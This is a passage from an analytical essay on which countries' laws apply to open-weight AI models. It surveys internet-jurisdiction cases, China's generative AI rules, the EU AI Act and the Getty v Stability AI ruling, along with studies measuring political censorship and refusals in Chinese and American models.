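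The core fits open weights well, because prosecuting a user after such harm comes too late. Users have little reason to complain that a foreign law is being imposed on them, because their own law forbids the same things. There is also some evidence that models can apply a refusal evenly. When the Oversight Board asked for material that justified or satirised violence against leaders, models refused at nearly the same rate for free countries (94%) and repressive ones (92%).

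Someone still has to choose what belongs in a small core, because counting the countries that ban something won't settle it. The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO finding that defamation is a crime in 160 countries, so a rule based on numbers alone could include defamation, even though the Human Rights Committee wants states to consider decriminalising it. The same rule could include fraud, which is illegal almost everywhere. A developer who includes nerve agents and leaves out defamation is judging which harms are worst.

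Borderline cases also require decisions. Countries disagree about whether drawings and fiction count as child sexual abuse material. A pharmacology student has good reason to ask how a nerve agent affects the body, so whoever trains the model has to decide at what point an explanation becomes help with a weapon.

Defenders can reply that every standard involves choices and that this one involves the fewest. A short published list is easier to criticise than thousands of refusals scattered through the weights, and a mistake in it blocks fewer lawful answers. This is a good reply as long as the list stays short, but a developer could easily add terrorism, then extremism, then "harmful information". For political speech, the small core is still the most defensible of the three versions, partly because it can be combined with local filters. The human rights test is also useful for deciding which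 additions to the core to reject and which local laws a deployer should resist.

### The facts on which the views part

Part of the disagreement over whose law to follow is a factual one about how far each country's law reaches. The home-law view is most attractive if distant countries can rarely act against a developer. But if Germany or Thailand can punish a foreign company for publishing weights, that company can't safely ignore their laws.

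The choice of law will affect few users if the published model files rarely contain built-in restrictions, or if deployers can easily remove them. But if the restrictions survive retraining and pass into products built on the model, people abroad have a much stronger complaint about rules they had no say in.

If one model could reliably vary its answers by country, a developer could respect German law in Germany without withholding anything in Ohio, and adaptive weights would be a serious alternative to a single standard. If it can't, the developer has to choose one set of built-in rules for everyone and leave local differences to the serving layer.

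## How far each country's law reaches a published model

Courts faced a similar problem long before language models, because people everywhere can open a web page posted in one country. Four disputes over web pages, search results and posts set the pattern for how far one country's order can reach.

### Four internet cases

In 2000 two French groups, the anti-racist league LICRA and the Union of Jewish Students of France, sued the American company Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. French law forbids displaying such items in public. Yahoo replied that its servers were in the United States, that the First Amendment protected the listings, and that it couldn't tell French visitors from others. The Paris court held that Yahoo had committed a wrong in France by letting people there see the items. Court-appointed experts estimated that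 Yahoo could identify about 70% of French visitors from their network addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked their nationality. The judge noted that Yahoo already showed French advertisements to visitors from France. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to block access from France, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day it failed to comply.

Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The trial judge agreed in 2001, reasoning that the First Amendment bars American courts from enforcing such an order. In 2006 an appeals court dismissed the case without deciding the free-speech question. Three of its eleven judges thought California had no jurisdiction over the French groups, and another three thought it was too early to decide the case, partly because the groups had never tried to collect the fines. By then Yahoo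 had banned most Nazi items from its auctions everywhere, for reasons it said had nothing to do with the order. The French court had asked only for a block in France, but Americans also lost listings that their own law protected.

EU law gives people the right to have certain links removed from search results for their name. Google removed such links only from its European sites, and the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined it €100,000 for leaving them on the others. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal in every member state, with measures that at least seriously discourage people searching there from reaching the links, but doesn't require removal worldwide. The court reasoned that many countries have no such right, or balance privacy against access to information differently, and that the EU's legislature hadn't struck that balance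 for people elsewhere. It added that EU law doesn't forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing the two interests.

Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, the same court accepted that a removal order could apply worldwide. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "lousy traitor" and a member of a "fascist party". After an Austrian court ordered its removal, Facebook blocked the post in Austria only. The Court of Justice held that the e-commerce directive sets no territorial limit on such orders, so national courts can decide how far they extend, within international law. Under the directive, an order can cover the original post, identical copies and posts with essentially the same message, but a host must look for similar posts only where it can recognise them without making its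 own assessment.

In *Google v Equustek* (2017), a trade secrets case, Canada's Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold an order that Google remove a distributor's sites from its search results worldwide. The distributor had formerly worked with Equustek, a small maker of networking equipment. It sold copies of Equustek's products, ignored court orders and left British Columbia. Google removed some of the distributor's pages from google.ca, but most of the buyers were outside Canada, so a Canadian block would have achieved little. The majority thought most countries would regard selling pirated products as wrong, and said Google could return to court if complying ever meant breaking a foreign law. Google later obtained an American ruling against enforcement in the United States, but a Canadian judge refused to change the order in 2018 because American law didn't forbid Google to comply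 with it.

Blocking by location gives both sides most of what they want when the harm is mainly local, which it was not in *Equustek*. France can keep an auction from people in France while Americans continue to see it, and neither country's courts have to apply the other's speech law. People can get around the block by disguising their network addresses, but the Court of Justice required only that it seriously discourage access.

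### Why a download escapes the block

A website can block by location because it receives a request for each page and can check where the request comes from. Downloaded weights run on the user's own machine, perhaps with no internet connection, and the developer receives no request. A repository can refuse downloads from addresses in a particular country, but one person who gets past the block can post the files for everyone else there. A block that misses one person in ten is therefore less effective for weights than it was for Yahoo's auction, which the other nine French visitors still didn't see.

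The kind of order that worked against Facebook doesn't suit a model either. Facebook could search for a particular post, but a model generates new text for each request, so a court can't give the developer a specific text to remove. The court could order the developer to stop distributing the weights or to publish a retrained version. Either order would change what people in other countries can download without affecting copies of the model already downloaded. A court that followed the reasoning in *Google v CNIL* would have good grounds for directing its order at a deployer with a website instead, since the deployer can still block by location.

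### China's rules for the mainland public

Article 2 of China's Interim Measures limits them to services for the mainland public and expressly excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* lists this exclusion among the notable changes from the April 2023 draft. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the final Measures as covering services to the domestic public but not research or internal uses.

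The Measures reach foreign companies that serve people in China. According to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, the draft covered any service the mainland public could use, wherever it came from, and OpenAI had reportedly begun blocking mainland users to stay outside Chinese law. Article 20 of the final Measures keeps a version of this reach by allowing the authorities to take technical measures against services from abroad. Nothing in the Measures extends them to a Chinese company's service for Germans or Americans.

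It is less clear whether posting weights counts as a service to the mainland public. Sun and Zeng asked whether "public" in the draft covered an open-source model that anyone could download and install, and the final text doesn't define the word either. Article 22 of the Measures, as published by the Chinese central government, defines providers as those who use generative AI to provide services, including through programmable interfaces "and other means". A regulator might treat a download as one of those other means. The developer could answer that it generates nothing for someone who downloads the files, and that whoever runs the model is the provider.

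If a download does count, Chinese law would lead to restrictions abroad even though it does not apply there. People in Shanghai and Stockholm can download the same files, so restrictions added to comply with Chinese rules would affect both. The developer could avoid this by releasing a separate version for foreign users and keeping it off Chinese repositories, although copies would probably still reach China.

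Other Chinese laws do reach conduct abroad. The Criminal Law, which makes it a crime to incite people to subvert state power, applies to Chinese citizens outside the country, with some leeway for minor offences. The Data Security Law imposes liability for handling data outside the mainland in ways that harm China's national security. A prosecutor might try to use either law against engineers whose model wrote calls to overthrow the Party. But both laws punish harmful acts, and neither requires a developer to make its model refuse questions from users abroad about the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

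The restrictions are most likely a side effect of serving the domestic market. Developers face the cost of training a second model, as well as pressure from Chinese customers. Sun and Zeng point out that when the law puts duties on the company providing the final service, that company has an incentive to pass the risk to the model's developer, for example by contract. A company in Shenzhen building a public chatbot on someone else's weights will prefer weights that already pass the tests. Even a developer with no public service of its own therefore has a commercial reason to train in the restrictions.

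European rules can also affect users outside Europe. The EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark it as machine-made. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that Anthropic built its text watermark into its models worldwide and explicitly linked the decision to the Act. Slaughter and May suspects that Anthropic did this partly to save on computing, because running different models for different regions is expensive. Americans who use those models therefore get a watermark that American law doesn't require. An open-weight developer has more reason to use one version for everyone, since it doesn't know where its users are.

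### When a model is on the EU market

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever they are established. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. One example in the European Commission's guidelines (2025) is uploading a model to a public repository for direct download on the Union market. A company that uploads a model it developed to another company's repository is the provider. A laboratory in Hangzhou can therefore become a provider under EU law without an office, customer or contract in Europe.

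The Act's roles differ from the everyday ones. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model and the AI system built around it can have different providers. A company that builds a chatbot on Qwen and offers it under its own brand is the system's provider. A "deployer", in the Act's narrower sense, uses a system under its own authority and not for purely personal purposes. A school that buys the chatbot for its pupils is a deployer, while someone running a model at home as a hobby is not.

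The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Only the copyright policy and the training summary are required for open-source models, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

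To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and make no money from access to the model. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires another licence above a certain number of users. The European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions for safety, and user checks that don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

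The European Commission's reading of the Act isn't binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* say this reading will guide its enforcement. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

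### Output that travels to Europe

Another clause covers providers and deployers outside the Union when people use their AI systems' output inside the Union. It was partly meant to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing the results back. The law firm Slaughter and May worries that the clause reaches much further, and that a single AI-generated item from the United States, India or China could bring its original provider under the Act if somebody shared it on social media in Europe.

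The Commission's final transparency guidelines, adopted in July 2026, narrow this reach. Incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use shouldn't by itself trigger the duties the guidelines cover. Slaughter and May note that it is still unclear how a provider would prove that a use was unauthorised, because other Commission guidance suggests that terms of use may not be enough.

The EU AI Act's clause on output used in the Union refers to AI systems, not models. If a Canadian hospital runs DeepSeek's R1 on its own computers and a patient emails one of the answers to a cousin in Vienna, the clause concerns the hospital's system, and the European Commission would probably consider that use incidental. DeepSeek's own duties depend on whether it placed the weights on the Union market, which it probably did by making them available to everyone.

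### Changing someone else's model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

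DeepSeek's V3 shows how high this is. It has 37 billion weights active for each piece of text it processes, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion such pieces, or tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active weight per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The threshold is a third of that, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Retraining the model on 100 million tokens, a large amount of text about Chinese politics, would take roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 50,000 times too few to reach the threshold.

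The Act's rules on models therefore pose little risk to a deployer that wants to remove a political slant, although Colville and colleagues warn that the Act may discourage retraining. Even if the retraining exceeded the computing threshold, the deployer's duties would cover only the modification and the data used for it. But the threshold is only an indication. Removing the safety refusals from a very capable model might change its systemic risk with very little training, and a court could give that change more weight than the amount of computing used.

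The Act sets separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in education and employment. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties for it. An amending regulation has postponed those duties until December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### How little of the Act concerns content

A developer can meet most of the Act's requirements for models without changing the model's political answers. The required copyright policy and training summary don't oblige the model to discuss 1989 or refuse to deny the Holocaust. According to the European Commission, companies that build on a model must be told where its training data came from and how the developer selected it. That information could expose some restrictions, but exempt open-source developers needn't supply it. A company deploying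 an open-weight model then has only the public summary of the training content, which may not reveal how the developer filtered it.

The rules for systemic risk come closer to regulating speech. Providers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks that include the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Regulators could in principle apply this to a model that spreads a government's false claims on a large scale. However, the duty is to manage a risk across the EU, and it doesn't list forbidden answers.

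Transparency rules for AI systems began to apply in August 2026. They require that people be told when they are talking to a machine, and that businesses and other deployers disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to Mayer Brown, the duty to mark generated content applies from 2 December 2026. None of these rules requires telling users which country's restrictions shaped an answer.

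The AI Act's clearest content rule is a ban, added by amendments published in July 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, among others). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers images, video and audio. According to Mayer Brown, it applies both to systems made for the purpose and to those put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output. Weights on their own aren't a system in the Act's sense, so the ban seems to fall on whoever builds an application from them. That builder will need its own safety measures if the model's developer trained none into the weights.

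The ban doesn't apply to any of the three requests in the running example. In Europe, national criminal law still governs Holocaust denial, and the European Commission states that its guidelines on models apply only to the AI Act.

### Licences that exclude territories

The Commission's guidelines also let a developer stay out of the European market. If a developer supplies a model to a company outside the Union, and that company builds it into a product sold in Europe, the developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for Europe, the company becomes the provider instead.

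Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan-A13B model forbids anyone to use, copy, modify or distribute the model or its output in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent's earlier licence for Hunyuan-Large excluded only the European Union.

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. All the Llama 4 models Meta released are multimodal. The exclusion depends on where the licensee is based, not where the model runs, and it expressly doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the model. A company based in Texas can therefore build a chatbot on Llama 4 and offer it in Munich, but a company based in Munich can't.

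Tencent's wording comes much closer than Meta's to what the Commission requires. Meta permits its model to reach Europeans inside other companies' products, so it would struggle to show that it had excluded use on the Union market. It probably remains the provider when the Texan company launches in Munich. Tencent's exclusion could still fail, because the guidelines allow it where the developer first supplies the model outside the Union, and a public repository that people in Munich can open may count as supplying it inside. The Commission doesn't specify whether a sentence in a licence is enough without a block on European downloads.

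A developer whose licence forbids use in Europe also takes a risk, because that licence isn't free and open-source in the Commission's sense and the model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption. This matters only if a court finds that the exclusion failed, since the developer is then a provider on the Union market with the full set of duties.

In practice these terms influence careful companies most. A bank in Frankfurt is unlikely to use a model it has no licence for, but a student there can download the files from a repository that doesn't check locations, or get a copy that someone else has posted. Tencent could sue the student for copyright infringement, if copyright covers weights at all, but the lawsuit would cost far more than the company could recover.

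The licence exclusions have even less effect on speech. A German who posts Holocaust denial commits the same offence whether or not Tencent licensed the model that wrote it. The model files are also identical everywhere, so an unlicensed user in Germany gets the same built-in restrictions as a licensed user in Brazil.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British copyright case tested whether model weights trained abroad can infringe copyright when they are brought into the UK. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights people in the UK could download. Tobitt (2025) reports that during the trial Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

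The remaining copyright claim concerned imports. British law forbids importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the term includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article.

In November 2025 the High Court ruled against Getty on this claim. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so downloaded weights could in principle qualify. But an infringing copy has to contain a copy, and she found that these weights had never contained one. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* summarises her reasoning that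 something isn't an infringing copy just because infringing copies were used to make it.

University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the UK ruling that companies can train their models abroad, beyond the reach of UK copyright law. But the ruling depended on a finding about one model. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that their weights therefore did contain copies. Whether bringing a model into a country breaks its copyright law may thus depend on whether the weights contain copies of protected works.

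The British position may also change. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" without being an actual copy. If that argument succeeds, a developer that trained a model in California could infringe British copyright by offering the weights for download in Britain.

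There is no equivalent ruling on speech, but the reasoning in the Getty judgment suggests one. If weights that can produce a picture aren't a copy of it, then weights that can produce Holocaust denial are hardly a published denial. Whoever generates and posts the text would be the better target. But another part of the judgment favours holding the developer responsible. Some images from Stable Diffusion carried Getty's watermark, which infringed its trade mark in limited circumstances. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that the judge held Stability responsible, rather than the user who typed the request, because Stability controlled the training data.

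### Who is bound in the running example

The table lists separately the laws that, by their own terms, apply to the Chinese developer, the American company and the two users in the running example, and the authorities that could enforce those laws. The American company is assumed to have no staff or property abroad.

| Party | Laws with a claim | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Chinese rules for its mainland service; EU AI Act, as provider of the model | China, easily; the EU, with difficulty unless the developer has property or business there |
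| American company | US law; EU AI Act, as provider of the chatbot; Chinese rules if mainland users can open the site; possibly German and Thai speech law | US authorities; the others mostly by blocking the site |
| User in Germany | German law; Thailand's Article 112, for the satire | Germany; Thailand only if the user travels there |
| User in Thailand | Thai law | Thailand |

China can close the developer's business, so in practice the developer will do whatever Chinese officials want, including things the Interim Measures don't require. Under the EU AI Act, the developer needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content if its licence qualifies as open-source and the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to withdraw or recall the model. A developer with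 nothing in Europe may not pay, and copies that people have already downloaded can't be recalled. The Commission would have more success with a repository that has an office in the EU.

If the developer's licence had clearly excluded Europe, the American company could become the model's provider when it opened its chatbot to Germans. It would then have to publish a summary of training content it had never seen. Slaughter and May make a similar complaint about high-risk systems, where the law can treat a user as the provider even though the user lacks the necessary knowledge and control.

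Germany's claim against the American company for the Holocaust-denial text is weaker than it first appears. In 2000 the Federal Court of Justice held that German law applied to Frederick Töben, an Australian who had posted denialist material on an Australian website, because people in Germany could read it. But another panel of the court took a narrower view of such offences in 2016, and Parliament's later clause on material from abroad wouldn't cover an American company with no base in Germany. It is also unclear whether an answer to a single user counts as public. Even if German prosecutors won a conviction, American courts don't enforce other countries' criminal penalties. A civil order over an insult would be little easier to enforce there, since a 2010 American statute bars courts from recognising foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

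The Chinese rules apply to the website if people in the mainland can use it. China could then block the company's site for giving them the account of 1989, even though the model is Chinese. The company can avoid this by refusing mainland users, as OpenAI reportedly did, and still answer everyone else.

The two users are much easier to reach than either company. German police can find the user in Germany if the Holocaust-denial text appears in public, and Thai police can arrest the user in Thailand over the satire. Thailand also claims authority over the satire requested in Germany. Germany's constitution bars it from extraditing its own citizens there, but the user could still be arrested on a visit to Thailand. In 2011 Thai police arrested Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American who had posted translated extracts from a banned biography of the king while living in Colorado. A Bangkok court sentenced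 him to two and a half years in prison, and he served about a year before receiving a royal pardon.

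## Whether home-country restrictions travel with the weights and last

Many studies have measured refusals and slant in Chinese models. The most useful tests for predicting what a company in Munich would get from a downloaded copy are those that ran the model outside the developer's service, because the developer's filters could not affect the results.

### Refusals on Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five foreign ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

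When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek also made serious errors more often, failing to convey the key facts in about 22% of its responses, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the foreign models on this measure. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu treat such errors as a sign of censorship but note that a model with little information on a subject may invent an answer.

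Training on censored Chinese text might be one reason Chinese models refuse more, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, the language of the question should matter a great deal. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. General weakness or caution doesn't explain the refusals either, since the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions.

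The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused least of the four Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its lower rate. Pan and Xu make no causal claim. Although their study appeared in February 2026, seven of its nine models date from 2023. They also queried the models through APIs, so some refusals may have come from filters rather than the models themselves.

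Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to separate refusals by filters from refusals by models. They asked 14 models from five countries to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and analysed 156,486 answers, of which 3.3% were refusals. They attributed a refusal to a filter if the service returned an error or gave exactly the same reply to many different questions, and otherwise to the model's training. By this test, filters produced some of the refusals from DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, but every model also produced some refusals of its own.

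DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and the Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Gemini, with its default filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. So a model can refuse most often on questions about politicians from its home country even if no speech law requires it.

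Noels and colleagues also measured soft censorship. They counted an omission when a model left out a point, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them. This part of the study is weaker because only 9 of the 57 figures born in China had a point that enough models mentioned, most of the models were Western, and models that write short answers naturally omit more. All 14 models are also old by now.

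### Models running outside the developer's service

In 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own machines. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studies DeepSeek's R1 and describes its restrictions as embedded in the version that people can run locally. It first examines a public set of 1,156 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The set was a poor test of Chinese restrictions because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the questions. Many of them asked for something harmful and only happened to mention China.

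They then built their own set of questions. They collected some from Twitter and Reddit, had a language model write more, and discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They kept the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored. Because R1 had censored every question in this set, it can't be used to measure how often R1 censors, so they had a language model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of the late 1950s that led to a catastrophic famine.

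In 97.3% of the 10,030 cases where R1 censored a question, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed almost all of the censorship. For example, when Naseh and colleagues asked about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

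The language of the question made some difference. R1 censored 99.6% of the questions in Chinese translation, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. A user asking in Korean or Farsi would get past the restriction somewhat more often than one asking in English, but not reliably.

Naseh and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's cloud and asked it the same 10,030 questions. V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference between V3 and R1, because the questions had been chosen based on R1's behaviour. Still, DeepSeek released the two models within weeks of each other and under the same laws, so the law evidently didn't fix how restrictive the published weights had to be.

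Later versions of V3 and R1 still favoured Beijing when the Oversight Board tested them in March 2026 on Google's cloud, with the optional content filters turned off. The Board asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest. V3 gave 60 clear answers about China's leaders and institutions, all favourable. R1's answers were favourable 84% of the time for China and 2% for Turkey. Neither model was running on DeepSeek's own service, so this slant almost certainly came from the weights.

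### The same request about different countries

Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models refuse political requests because they are cautious about politics everywhere. They wrote 216 requests, each with versions about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. All the requests involved lawful, non-violent politics, such as writing a statement or organising a petition. The models included the recent Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The table gives the share of requests that each group refused in English.

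| Models | Request about China | Request about a foreign democracy | Request about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't produce a gap of 62 percentage points between otherwise identical requests. In one case, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the petition was in China, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

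The Chinese-developed models also refused 59.7% of requests that would help bring people together, compared with 32.6% of those that only expressed a view. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action. This similarity makes it more likely that the refusals reflect Chinese political priorities, but it doesn't show how those priorities got into the models.

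When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models were more evasive, redirecting the user or giving heavily qualified help in 23% of answers, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between China and the foreign democracy was also 42 points smaller in Chinese. A German company that tested a Chinese model only in English, and counted only refusals, could badly misjudge what its Chinese-speaking customers would get.

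The experiment is weaker evidence about the weights than the 86.1% suggests. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals, so filters may account for part of that figure. The two small open-weight models had a gap of only about 15 points, but one of them is American and both are much smaller than the leading Chinese models. The result for R1 is better evidence that a large Chinese model can have strong restrictions in its weights.

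### Filters in five Chinese services

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined the restrictions outside the weights in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In March 2025, they tested the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance (Doubao). They asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, 240 in all, and repeated the full set five times.

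They recorded the traffic between the service and the user's browser, which let them see text that the service had sent and then hidden. When they asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the model named Xi Jinping and described his position. The full answer reached the browser, but the service replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

All five services could block a question before the model answered or remove an answer while the model was writing it. Three could also stop after a web search. Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. In four of the services, the filters on questions blocked the same ones every time. Filters on answers were much less consistent. A service removed its answer to a question at least once in 349 cases, but it did so in all five trials in only 29 of them. This is partly because a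 model words its answer differently each time, so a forbidden name may or may not appear.

The models themselves seldom refused. In 6,000 trials, Ablove and colleagues noticed 57 refusals that came from a model rather than a filter, 36 of them from DeepSeek. The refusals were also inconsistent. A question that produced one did so in about three out of five trials on average. Qwen's account of the foreign minister Qin Gang's dismissal also varied. It described the dismissal as a normal rotation of officials in one of five trials and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair in the other four.

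Ablove and colleagues call these observations about the models anecdotal, and the count of 57 is probably too low as a measure of what the weights would refuse, because the model had no chance to refuse a question that a filter had blocked. Not every answer that a filter removed was frank, since naming Xi could be enough to get it removed. But in about 62% of the 230 exchanges that DeepSeek's service blocked, the model had already started to answer, so DeepSeek clearly wasn't relying on the model to stay silent.

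The study also complicates the way Noels and colleagues separated filters from training. DeepSeek's model used an identical apology every time it refused, and R1 uses that apology too, so identical wording doesn't prove that a filter wrote the refusal.

Foreigners who use these services get the Chinese filters too. Ablove and colleagues tried the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same kinds of blocking.

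### How much compliance the weights need

Ablove and colleagues conclude that training alone is too unreliable to satisfy strict legal controls, so providers also need filters. But providers can't rely on filters alone under the Chinese standard, because the standard's 90% test applies to the model's unfiltered answers and leaves only the remaining failures for a filter to catch.

Much of what researchers have found in Chinese weights fits this arrangement. The models strongly tend to give approved answers, but this varies with language and wording, and a model may not answer the same question consistently from day to day. R1 was far more restrictive than a 90% pass mark would seem to require, and V3 was much less so. Both models came out before the standard took effect, although an earlier technical document already set tests for providers.

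In China, filters outside the weights already handle much of a developer's compliance. This weakens one defence of exporting models with restrictions built in, that a Chinese developer has to put all its compliance in the weights.

### American models and foreign speech laws

Restrictions can also spread without any legal order to the developer. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, US-developed models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of the same requests when they were about a foreign democracy. Chinese law doesn't require GPT-5.5 or Claude to treat China differently for users elsewhere.

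The Oversight Board found a similar pattern across more countries. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. For each target, it asked ten models from six companies for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three opinions and two pieces about violence. It made each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. It sent all the requests in English from Australia.

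The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. They refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups, so the difference did not extend to every kind of request. It also varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast never refused a flyer or limerick, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% for the restrictive places and 16% for the permissive ones.

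The result for Llama 4 Maverick is the most relevant to open weights because Meta has published the model's weights, so anyone can run a copy. The model refused 30% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and none of those about the permissive ones. It refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Thailand's king, and likewise for Cambodia's king and Xi. One refusal mentioned that criticising government leaders might be illegal in China. Someone in Australia who downloaded this American model could therefore encounter a restriction that resembles Thai law.

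Other results fit less well with the idea that models copy national speech laws. Llama wrote all five flyers against Turkey's President Erdoğan, although Turkey prosecutes people for insulting him. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate among the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. It may have learned to avoid internationally contentious subjects, or subjects that often appear beside warnings about China.

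The Board couldn't determine the cause. It tested only ten places, chosen for their laws, and they differ in many other ways. If a developer trained a model to avoid putting protesters at risk, for example, the model might refuse most often where protesting is dangerous. When models said there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, they mentioned risk in 57% of their explanations, compared with 12% for permissive governments. This hints that such training may be a cause, but the Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. The 34% and 14% figures show an association with restrictive laws, but they can't show that any government asked for the refusals.

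### Chinese state media in training data

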